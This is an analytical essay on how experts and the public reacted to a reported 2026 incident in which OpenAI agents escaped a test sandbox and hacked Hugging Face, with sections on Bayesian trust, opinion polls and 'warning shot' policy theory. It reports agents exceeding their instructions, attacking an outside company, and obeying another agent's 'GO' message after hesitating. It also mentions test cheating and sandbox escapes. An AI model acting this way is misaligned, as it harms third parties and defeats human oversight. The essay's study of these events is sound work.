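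Higgins has a better point about what METR could examine. METR's remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the break-in, so METR could not determine how much of the agents' success came from skill rather than weak defences. The evidence for the agents' skill comes mainly from the two companies' technical accounts.

Newport's version of the argument is that nothing surprising happened, which seems to support the claim that the reports are marketing but actually weakens it. He cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that someone had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were "unsurprised" when one came. If insiders expected their models to be able to do this, the reports were not exaggerating what the models could do. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander grants that the attack combined two known things,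 AI's tendency to cheat on tests and its skill at hacking, but thinks that playing the incident down for that reason misses the point.

Some accounts did overstate the models' abilities. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's count with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. What had sounded like the work of one brilliant agent was a mass effort that used enormous amounts of computing time. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, and they also got in each other's way. One posted on the message board that another group was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

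Newton also overstated the attack when he wrote that it seemed to meet the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. That level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. A break-in at one company with an unusually exposed service falls well short of that. In August OpenAI said only that its newer Astra models may have such abilities.

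### "The only intent comes from the prompt"

Another Bluesky user, Archer, told Newton that finding intent in statistics is a category error, and that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." Another user, Geoff, said that the model wasn't sentient and had learned from science fiction and hacker stories on Reddit. Newport makes a similar argument in more technical terms, saying it is nonsensical to think that a language model could develop malicious intent, given its static architecture. He also tells readers outside cybersecurity that they have little to worry about personally.

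Floods and computer viruses are dangerous without having intentions, so an AI system's lack of intentions isn't reassuring. Newton replies that a company won't much care whether the AI system stealing its data is sentient. He adds that if models do learn to misbehave from science fiction, people should worry more, since there is a great deal of it. Newport thinks the attack happened because language models make unpredictable plans. That explanation isn't comforting either, because software that can break into things should be predictable.

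Archer's more specific claim, that all the intent came from the prompt, can be checked against the transcripts. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure and that its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. However one describes this process, the instruction that restarted the attack came from another program.

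Newton says that all these arguments are invitations to stop thinking about AI. That fairly describes the replies he quotes, though people who answer a columnist on Bluesky are not a representative sample of the public. But it is unfair to many other sceptics. Anil Seth, for example, attacked Patel's account but still wrote that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must massively improve their testing.

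### Gary Marcus and the sceptics who were alarmed

Gary Marcus has spent years arguing that AI companies oversell their products, but his scepticism about hype did not lead him to dismiss this incident. At first he did urge calm. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) recalls telling readers that good security practice could probably have prevented the attack, and that it was "not quite as bad as it seemed" because it happened in an exercise with some safeguards off. On 4 September he still stood by both points, but he was also "freaked out" because he considered OpenAI too irresponsible to look after the technology it was developing.

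By the end of the month, Gary Marcus was calling for outside rules. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) came out the same day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had ignored employees' warnings. Marcus called the report the nightmare he had been warning about for three years, but he still wrote of "so-called rogue agents" that do what they are programmed to do.

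Eve (2026) quotes a September newsletter by Ed Zitron, another prominent critic of the AI business, who called the attack "dangerous, reckless" and said somebody should go to prison for it.

Marcus and Zitron could be this alarmed because their fear does not depend on the machines being brilliant. A reckless company can do plenty of damage with a mediocre product, and people who already think AI companies are dishonest are easily persuaded that one was reckless. Marcus's position is weakest in its phrase about programming, because the agents broke the limits in their test instructions. His reassurance about the missing safeguards is also less convincing now that Transluce has traced attacks to ordinary data retrieval.

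### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Exaggerated warnings could still do harm by making people ignore accurate ones. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly with tornadoes. Most tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people who have lived through more false alarms take fewer precautions.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed people who had been under a warning and reported in 2015 that fewer of them took shelter in counties with higher false-alarm rates. These people had little idea how high their local rate was, so it is hard to see how the rate could have changed their behaviour. But in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke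 Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether the residents of the Southeast they surveyed would act. Residents who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

The cry-wolf effect may well be real for tornadoes, but it is not reliable enough to assume in an unrelated field. Casualties are better evidence than survey answers, though Simmons and Sutter had to separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that makes a tornado deadly.

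People should find it harder to count false alarms about AI than false alarms about tornadoes. A tornado warning names a place and a time, and within the hour everybody knows whether it was right. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 had no deadline, and the company released the model in stages partly to prevent the misuse it feared, so the absence of misuse does not prove that the worry was unfounded. But people may forgive a forecaster's honest mistake much more readily than an AI warning they suspect was an advertisement, since nobody thinks the National Weather Service profits from tornadoes.

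An incident report describes something that has already happened, so false warnings give people little reason to doubt it. If years of hype have made people dismissive, it is probably of predictions. The Engagious focus groups fit this distinction, since an account of the attack persuaded participants where executives' forecasts had not.

Incident reports can still produce false alarms when people add predictions or embellishments to them. Higgins cites a post by the congressman Ted Lieu about agents that chose a leader and had "kamikaze" members. METR did find that some agents coordinated others, but readers who later learn how much of the drama was metaphor may also discount the break-in. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raised this concern early, in a post that Alexander reproduces. He objected to people who took the incident as proof that methods for training models to behave well don't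 work, because he suspected that OpenAI had not applied such training to some of the models involved. He feared that people who worry about AI would overclaim and "look foolish when more evidence comes out."

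## Why the same report moves audiences in different directions

Within days, readers of OpenAI's 21 July announcement were drawing incompatible lessons from it. Klonick sorted them into three groups by how they explained the intrusion.

Some people attributed the incident to how good OpenAI's models are, and were delighted. Klonick's example is Clement Delangue, whose own company was the victim and who found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" Others agreed about the models but were frightened. Sean Cassidy, who runs information security at the financial technology firm Plaid, thought his field had never had a more important day. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, compared the most advanced models to biological weapons and renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI. A third group blamed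 the company. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits described "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams remarked that what one person calls a sandbox escape, another would call an admission that the sandbox was built wrong.

Klonick's list leaves out the people who dismissed the report altogether. Some Bluesky users, for example, told Casey Newton that it was a sales pitch, or that a program without intentions is nothing to fear.

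### Two questions behind the four reactions

Two questions generate all four reactions: how capable are the models, and is the company careful enough to be trusted with them?

| | The company is careful enough | The company is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **The models are very capable** | Impressed: a remarkable technology had an accident on the way to being useful | Alarmed: a powerful system is in the hands of people who can't control it |
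| **The models are nothing special** | Dismissive: nothing much happened, or OpenAI arranged it | Critical of the company: ordinary software got out because of bad engineering |

The hoax theory belongs under "careful enough" even though its believers think OpenAI is dishonest, because a company that staged a break-in had its models under control the whole time. Miotti fits less neatly than Cassidy, because someone who wants a ban probably thinks that no company could be careful enough with a superintelligent system. The alarmed group worries about the gap between the power of the models and the care taken with them, and a large enough increase in power will open that gap even at a well-run company.

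The table groups people by what they believe, not by how alarmed they are. Gary Marcus belongs with OpenAI's critics, and by September he was as alarmed as anyone. His growing alarm about the company's carelessness did not change his view of the agents, which shows that a person can change their mind about one without changing it about the other.

Many people treated OpenAI's weak sandbox and its models' capability as competing explanations, so the worse the sandbox looked, the less impressive the models seemed. When either of two causes could explain an event, learning that one was present makes the other less likely, which statisticians call "explaining away". This reasoning applies to the escape but not to the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened outside the sandbox. On the evidence available by the autumn, the models were very capable and OpenAI was careless with them. That supports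 the alarmed group's factual beliefs, though it doesn't settle whether Miotti's ban is a good idea.

### Judging evidence by its conclusion

One explanation for the split is that people accept evidence they like and look for flaws in evidence they don't, which psychologists call biased assimilation. In the classic 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies the researchers had made up, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't.

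One invented study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The before-and-after study favoured the death penalty for half the students and counted against it for the other half, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results. The students read a short summary of each study's result, then a description of its methods, some criticisms and the supposed authors' replies. They rated how well the researchers had carried out each study and how convincing it was.

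Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each read one study that agreed with them and one that didn't. Both groups rated the study that agreed with them more highly, and they judged the same method to be sound or flawed depending on whether they welcomed its result. Afterwards, both groups reported holding their original views more strongly, so the mixed evidence seemed to have pushed them further apart.

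The finding about ratings has held up better than the one about people's views moving apart. Lord and his colleagues had asked students how much they thought their views had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, students again reported becoming more extreme, but their stated attitudes before and after did not show this. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found in 1996 that polarisation was only one of several ways people responded to such evidence. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. On average, people moved towards the position the evidence supported, including those who had initially opposed it.

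Biased assimilation could explain why a sceptic about AI accepts the story of the leaky sandbox at once but wants proof of the unknown flaws, while someone who fears AI does the reverse. It is a poor reason, though, to expect that reporting an incident will make sceptics more sceptical. The experiments also used policy questions on which people had long held opinions, whereas most people had no settled opinion about AI agents in July 2026.

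Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy in 1984. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little, but asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias. A reader who called OpenAI's announcement an advertisement could try this by imagining that OpenAI had instead announced that its agents had never left the sandbox. A reader who would have doubted that too distrusts OpenAI, while one who would have believed it without question is judging the evidence by its conclusion.

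### Reasoning correctly from different views of the source

People can distrust OpenAI without making any error in reasoning. Two people can read the same account, apply the same rule and reach very different conclusions because they disagree about when the company would publish an account like it.

Suppose a company publishes an account of an attack by its own agents. Before reading it, two people have the same prior, or starting probability: both think there is a 20% chance that events of this kind happened as the company will describe them. Both also think there is a 60% chance that the company would publish the account if it were accurate, since companies sometimes keep quiet. They disagree about how likely the company would be to publish an inaccurate account. The trusting reader says 5%, while the suspicious reader, who thinks a dramatic story is good for business, says 40%.

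Suppose there are 100 such situations. The account is accurate in 20 of them, and the company publishes it in 12 of those. In the other 80, the account is inaccurate. The trusting reader expects the company to publish in only 4 of these, so 12 of the 16 published accounts would be accurate, or 75%. The suspicious reader expects it to publish in 32, so 12 of 44 would be accurate, or 27%. They disagree even though neither has made a mistake or wants a particular conclusion to be true.

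The same calculation is quicker with odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies a person's starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Both readers start with odds of 1 to 4. The company's account has a likelihood ratio of 12 for the trusting reader (0.6 divided by 0.05) but only 1.5 for the suspicious one (0.6 divided by 0.4).

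Independent evidence closes most of the gap. Suppose the victim's own logs are ten times more likely to look as they do if the account is accurate than if it isn't. The suspicious reader's odds that the account is accurate rise from 12:32 to 120:32, or from 27% to 79%. The trusting reader goes from 75% to 97%. The gap between them shrinks from 48 percentage points to 18, although the suspicious reader thinks no better of the company than before.

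That calculation depends on the victim being independent of the company. If the two were working together on a hoax, the victim's logs would look the same whether or not the attack was real, so their likelihood ratio would be 1. The theory that OpenAI staged the incident therefore becomes harder to believe with each new witness, because that witness would also have to be part of the hoax.

Both readers in this example moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Readers can also reasonably move in opposite directions. If the suspicious reader thought the company would publish an inaccurate account with probability 0.8, because it mostly speaks up when it has something to sell, reading the account would lower their belief from 20% to 16%. This is roughly the position of people who said AI companies' security reports always read as marketing.

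A real announcement also contains many claims, and a careful reader will trust some more than others. OpenAI had little reason to invent its slow detection of the attack, so even somebody who dislikes the company could sensibly use 0.05 for that claim. The claim that its models are state-of-the-art hackers makes OpenAI look good, so the same reader might use 0.4. With the same prior for each claim, that reader would be 75% confident that OpenAI was careless and 27% confident that its models were state-of-the-art hackers. Guido and Williams's group hold those beliefs, and the reader reached them from a single document without any bias about AI.

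This model does not prove that people reasoned well. The reader may have chosen the 0.4 because they wanted a reason to reject the story, which would be biased assimilation. A better test is how people respond to independent evidence. When the victim confirms the story, people who doubted the source should change their minds, while those who objected to the conclusion will look for something wrong with the victim. Some people who replied to Newton did the latter, finding it suspicious that Hugging Face had not sued.

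Independent evidence can settle what happened without settling what it means. Cassidy and Guido could agree about every line in Hugging Face's logs and still disagree about whether the next model will be harder to contain, or whether a company that failed once will learn from it. Those are predictions, and the logs are compatible with several of them. The suspicious reader who reaches 79% has been persuaded only that the break-in took place, and still has to choose a square in the table.

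### Did the general public move?

Most of the people quoted so far work on AI, work in security or write about technology. Finding out whether other people changed their minds would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after 21 July. Hardly any pollsters seem to have done this, and Our World in Data warns that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare.

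Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the best picture of opinion just before OpenAI's disclosure. Its survey of 1,320 American adults ended on 19 July, two days before the disclosure, and 1,241 of them had answered many of the same questions in February and March. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years was 42% in the earlier survey and 39% in the later one, a difference well within the margin of error. The share went from 45% to 41% among Democrats and from 38% to 36% among Republicans.

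Over the same months, opposition to building data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. It rose by 12 points among Democrats, to 69%, and by 15 points among Republicans, to 54%. This four-month change happened before Americans could have heard that OpenAI's agents had attacked anyone. Anyone who attributes a shift in opinion in the autumn to the incidents has to rule out a trend like this one.

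The nearest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Quinnipiac University's polls. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to bring more harm than good to their own daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share was 59% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 52% among Republicans. Quinnipiac repeated the question for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, and got 53%. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% in both 2026 polls.

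That is good evidence against a large change in how people expect AI to affect their own lives, but it could easily miss a small one, since the March poll alone had a margin of error of 3.3 points. It also doesn't directly measure how people reacted to the incident. A person could be horrified that agents broke into a company and still expect AI to cause only minor annoyances in their own life.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In March, 80% were concerned about AI in general, which includes jobs, deepfakes and children's homework. Because the questions differed, the two figures don't show that worry fell after the incidents.

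In response to another September question, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. This was after two months of stories about rogue agents, but there is no earlier figure to show whether the 33% had grown.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports a poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That worry is close to a description of an agent incident. But the results CBS News published from a May poll covered matters such as jobs, so they don't show how many people had the same worry before July either.

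In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from 24 to 28 September, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the first figure at 63% in February, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 75%. Depending on how they would have answered if pushed, public concern about the pace either held steady or fell between the two polls. Neither possibility suggests that the incidents caused a surge of alarm.

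### Where the parties separated

The overall figures may hide shifts that cancel out. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans in late May and early June, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. When AP-NORC later asked a similar question, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. Republicans may have become less concerned over the summer, perhaps because President Trump argued against slowing down. But the two pollsters asked their questions in different ways, so the change might not be real.

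YouGov has better evidence of a political split, because for years it has used the same question to ask how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 Americans who answered were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

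That is a rise of 19 points among liberals and essentially no change among conservatives, but the rise took place over three years, and the overall figure did not climb steadily. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for late 2024, and YouGov found concern rising again between March and the middle of 2025, a year before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face attack. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending humanity, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but would be very bad can honestly answer either "very concerned" or "not very concerned".

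The poll closest in time to the big September disclosures, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), suggested that concern was growing. From 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Even if concern was growing, the incidents were not the only possible cause. That month the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings. A poll taken after both the incidents and the warnings cannot show which of them people were responding to.

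### The survey that was under way on 21 July

One survey could come much closer to an answer. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August, and OpenAI's announcement came in the middle of that period. Political scientists use such coincidences of timing as natural experiments. If nothing else changed, people who answered on 22 July should resemble people who answered on 19 July, except that they had the chance to hear the news.

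Nobody seems to have published the Rutgers results split by date. If responses came in at an even rate, about 2,900 people answered before 21 July and 2,200 on or after it. With groups of that size, a difference of about three percentage points would be statistically significant, though the threshold would be somewhat higher after allowing for the weighting. The comparison would need care because people who answer a survey early often differ from those who answer late, and this was an online panel that filled quotas, not a random sample. It would also cover only the first 12 days, and most of the Engagious participants in August had still not heard of the attack. But the researchers already have the data, and the analysis would take little work.

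The results for the whole survey period show another political reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed, at 46%. The incidents cannot have caused much of this reversal, since more than half of the survey period came before the announcement. But it does mean Democrats and Republicans probably had different expectations of AI when they heard the news. They were much closer on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation of AI.

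### Worrying about AI and caring about it

Worry may also have had little room to grow. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increasing use of AI in daily life. That figure rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became popular, and had stayed within two points of that level since.

Many voters who thought AI was dangerous did not see it as an urgent issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and about 2% both thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two.

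Most of the autumn polls would miss a change in that second number. If the incidents persuaded some of the worried 27% to choose a candidate partly because of AI, the share of people who are concerned would stay the same, but politicians would still notice.

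## What makes an incident a warning shot

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger and that could prompt them to act against it. The phrase comes from soldiers and sailors, who miss on purpose to send a message. Nobody meant the Hugging Face attack as a message, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people were calling it a warning shot within days. OpenAI itself used the phrase on 26 August. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack for METR, warned in the subtitle of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this warning shot "might be the last one we get".

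People who fear advanced AI have spent years using forecasts to try to persuade governments to act, mostly without success. Many hope that a frightening but survivable incident will persuade them.

### Accidents, near misses and focusing events

An accident is an event whose harm nobody intended. A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but by chance did not. In policy studies, a focusing event is a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a problem and can lead to new policy. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster*, a 1997 book about earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He also required the event to be rare, to hurt a particular place or community, and to become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time.

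The Hugging Face attack was an accident on OpenAI's part. It was also a near miss because, as Booth points out, the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. It is less clearly a focusing event, because the story came out in instalments over more than two months.

Some near misses go unheeded. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the firm that had designed the reactor urged the firm to send clearer instructions to other plants, but it didn't. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

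### Gwern's objection

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The essay's example is Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in early 2023, when it threatened some users. People already worried about AI saw the threats as an early sign of hostile machines. Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch, and people online turned Sydney into songs and memes. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so the incident did not settle who was right.

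Sceptics often say they will take a risk seriously once there has been a warning shot. Branwen replies that this is circular, because they will call an event a warning shot only if it convinces them. Early misbehaviour by a weak system also tends to look clumsy or even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill somebody. And since the disaster did not happen, people can always take the event as reassurance. People cite the nuclear close calls of the Cold War as evidence either that the world was lucky or that the danger was overblown.

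Organisations can adopt the second reading without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Earlier shuttles had returned with damaged seals, so engineers and managers came to accept the damage. OpenAI's security staff may have made a similar mistake when they let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June.

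Branwen is right that people have to interpret an event before it can serve as a warning. The causes and remedies of a disaster can be disputed even when its place and date are obvious, as Birkland (2019) argues, contrary to an assumption in his earlier work. But Branwen's conclusion that there will be no warning shots doesn't follow, because people can say in advance what would change their minds and then check.

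It is hard to get people to stick to what they agreed would count as a warning shot. Holly Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, recalls that people in AI safety once agreed that "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, would be a reason to shut everything down. When an Anthropic experiment produced something like it, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant, and no shutdown followed.

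### The hopeful argument, step by step

For an incident to lead to good regulation, six conditions have to be met. It has to come before any catastrophe. Somebody has to disclose it, people have to believe it, and they have to see it as a sign of a wider danger. Governments then have to adopt binding policy, and the policy has to fit the danger.

**An incident comes first.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the most dangerous AI systems will give any warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make the clumsy mistakes that let its opponents stop it, so any AI that fails visibly must be much weaker. The reply is that weaker systems come first and do fail visibly, as they did in 2026. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model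 can be skilled enough to break into a company and still too careless to hide it. This answers the doubt about whether incidents will occur, but leaves open how much they can teach anyone about stronger systems.

**Somebody discloses it.** Companies have obvious reasons to keep incidents quiet. Victims and outside researchers can find traces without a company's help, as they did on the German wiki, but only if agents reach somebody else's systems. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours notes in *'Warning shots' for AI* that there is still no independent account of the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. A company can also disclose an incident so quietly that hardly anybody notices. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Mythos model had escaped a sandbox and posted on public web pages, but the report was deep inside a 244-page document.

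**People believe it.** Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. The cause was easier to establish in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI came forward five days after the victim's report and the two companies' logs matched. It could be far harder in other cases. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with an AI's help might carry no trace of the AI's involvement.

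**They see a wider danger.** *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several alarming events that had little effect on policy. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. People directed both campaigns, so neither was an agent incident, but both showed that AI could do much of the work of a serious attack.

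*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the Hugging Face attack drew wide attention partly because the AI companies stressed its importance. That is plausible, and it conflicts with the idea that company announcements only breed suspicion. But no human had chosen Hugging Face as a target, and Hugging Face was willing to talk publicly. Either fact could explain why the attack had a higher signal value than the earlier cases, and there are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

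People who see a wider danger in an incident may disagree about what that danger is. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) drew the lesson that hospitals, utilities and banks could face greater risks as more capable systems spread. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes how the argument had moved within a week to models that anyone can download, which some people feared would soon match the closed models behind the attack. Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence, and many of them signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models.

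**Governments adopt binding policy.** Legislatures are slow, companies lobby, and public attention may move on before a vote. The usual answer is that attention only has to last long enough to pass a law that somebody has already written. Research on policy change and several of the historical cases below give this answer some support.

**The policy fits.** Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI companies argue that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. They also recall that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated, because some officials already wanted to. They see some hope in the Iraq example, because prepared politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

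Whether that would be a good fit depends on what someone thinks the danger is. Klonick worries that hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes and wants them to deal with careless testing first. Yudkowsky and Soares would find rules about testing far too weak. They compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA, whose engineers could trace the probable causes of the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967 and redesign the spacecraft. They argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. METR and OpenAI learned a good deal about the beliefs and goals of the Hugging Face agents, but OpenAI could offer only suspicions about how training had produced them.

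### What happens when the steps are multiplied

Suppose an incident has happened, and there is a 90% chance that it is disclosed. If so, there is a 70% chance that people believe the disclosure, then a 50% chance that they see a wider danger, a 40% chance that this leads to binding policy, and a 50% chance that the policy fits the danger. These numbers are invented, and none of them is very low, but the chance that all five steps happen is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.063, or about 6%.

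The arithmetic is correct, but this way of reasoning has a poor record. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

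Each probability estimate should assume that all the earlier steps have gone right. An incident that has already persuaded people of a wider danger is probably dramatic and well documented, so it is more likely than most to produce a law. Someone who estimates each step separately can easily miss this and set the later probabilities too low. There may also be other routes to the same result. The Engagious participants supported mandatory incident reports whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a government could adopt that policy without persuading them of any wider danger.

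The chance that at least one incident in a long series succeeds could also be much higher than the 6% for a single incident. If eleven incidents each had an independent 6.3% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 51%. They would not really be independent, because each would face the same lobbyists and distracted legislators. Repetition could help by weakening the belief that each case was a fluke, but it could also hurt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each escape attempt to be only slightly more competent than the last, so that none is ever news.

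The numbers can also change. If advocates prepared a well-designed bill in advance, and this raised the chances of binding policy and of a good fit to 80% each, the total would rise from 6% to 20%, even if the incident and people's understanding of it stayed the same. Someone who treats the 6% as fixed might give up on the preparation that could raise it.

### A checklist for a successful warning shot

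Some supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development have a different list of requirements for a successful warning shot. It must be likely to occur, and to occur while there is still time to act. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further AI development. Somebody must also have a workable response ready. After applying most of these tests to AI-assisted pandemics, several military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, the supporters concluded that there may well never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response.

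Autonomous rogue systems were left for later work, but the Hugging Face attack is still easy enough to assess as a warning shot. Attribution is clear because OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. Whether the attack was unexpected is less clear, since some of OpenAI's own staff were reportedly unsurprised.

The incident was not very visceral, because hardly anybody outside the two companies felt it. By contrast, many people felt the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company shut down its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved, although the hackers never touched the pipeline's controls. In 2015 hackers had cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which was more impressive technically, but people outside the security world took little notice.

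The framework assumes a particular goal by requiring that people turn against AI development. An incident that led governments to fund better defences and require stronger sandboxes would count as a failure under this framework, because AI companies could keep building more capable systems. Someone who thinks the main danger is careless testing could call the same outcome a success.

### Policy windows and fading attention

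The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is an influential account of why some shocks change policy, and it drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three largely separate streams. In one, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In another, specialists develop and argue over possible solutions, often for years. The third is politics, such as elections and changes in public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs can attach their favoured solution to the problem of the moment.

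On this account, a disaster mostly affects the first stream. It can make a problem hard to ignore, but legislators still need a bill and the votes to pass it. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

The Exxon Valdez spill is an example of a policy window that people were ready to use. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, and Birkland credits public outrage at the visible damage with ending the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, 17 months after the spill, though most of the work behind it came earlier.

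Kingdon's framework has trouble explaining why policy often stays the same for decades even though problems and proposals keep arriving. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) draws on Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who argued in 1993 that a small group often holds a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. Policy changes in bursts, when the monopoly breaks down. The theory predicts little change if AI incidents remain a technical matter for the companies and their chosen evaluators. A police department or a health ministry that complains in public brings in people who define the problem differently.

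The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1972 why the bursts end. In his issue-attention cycle, a problem exists before the public notices it. A dramatic event then alarms people and makes them confident that society can solve the problem. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They grow bored or discouraged, and their attention moves to another issue. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority while its causes benefit many others. AI incidents fit that description quite well so far, since few people have been hurt and more than a billion use AI.

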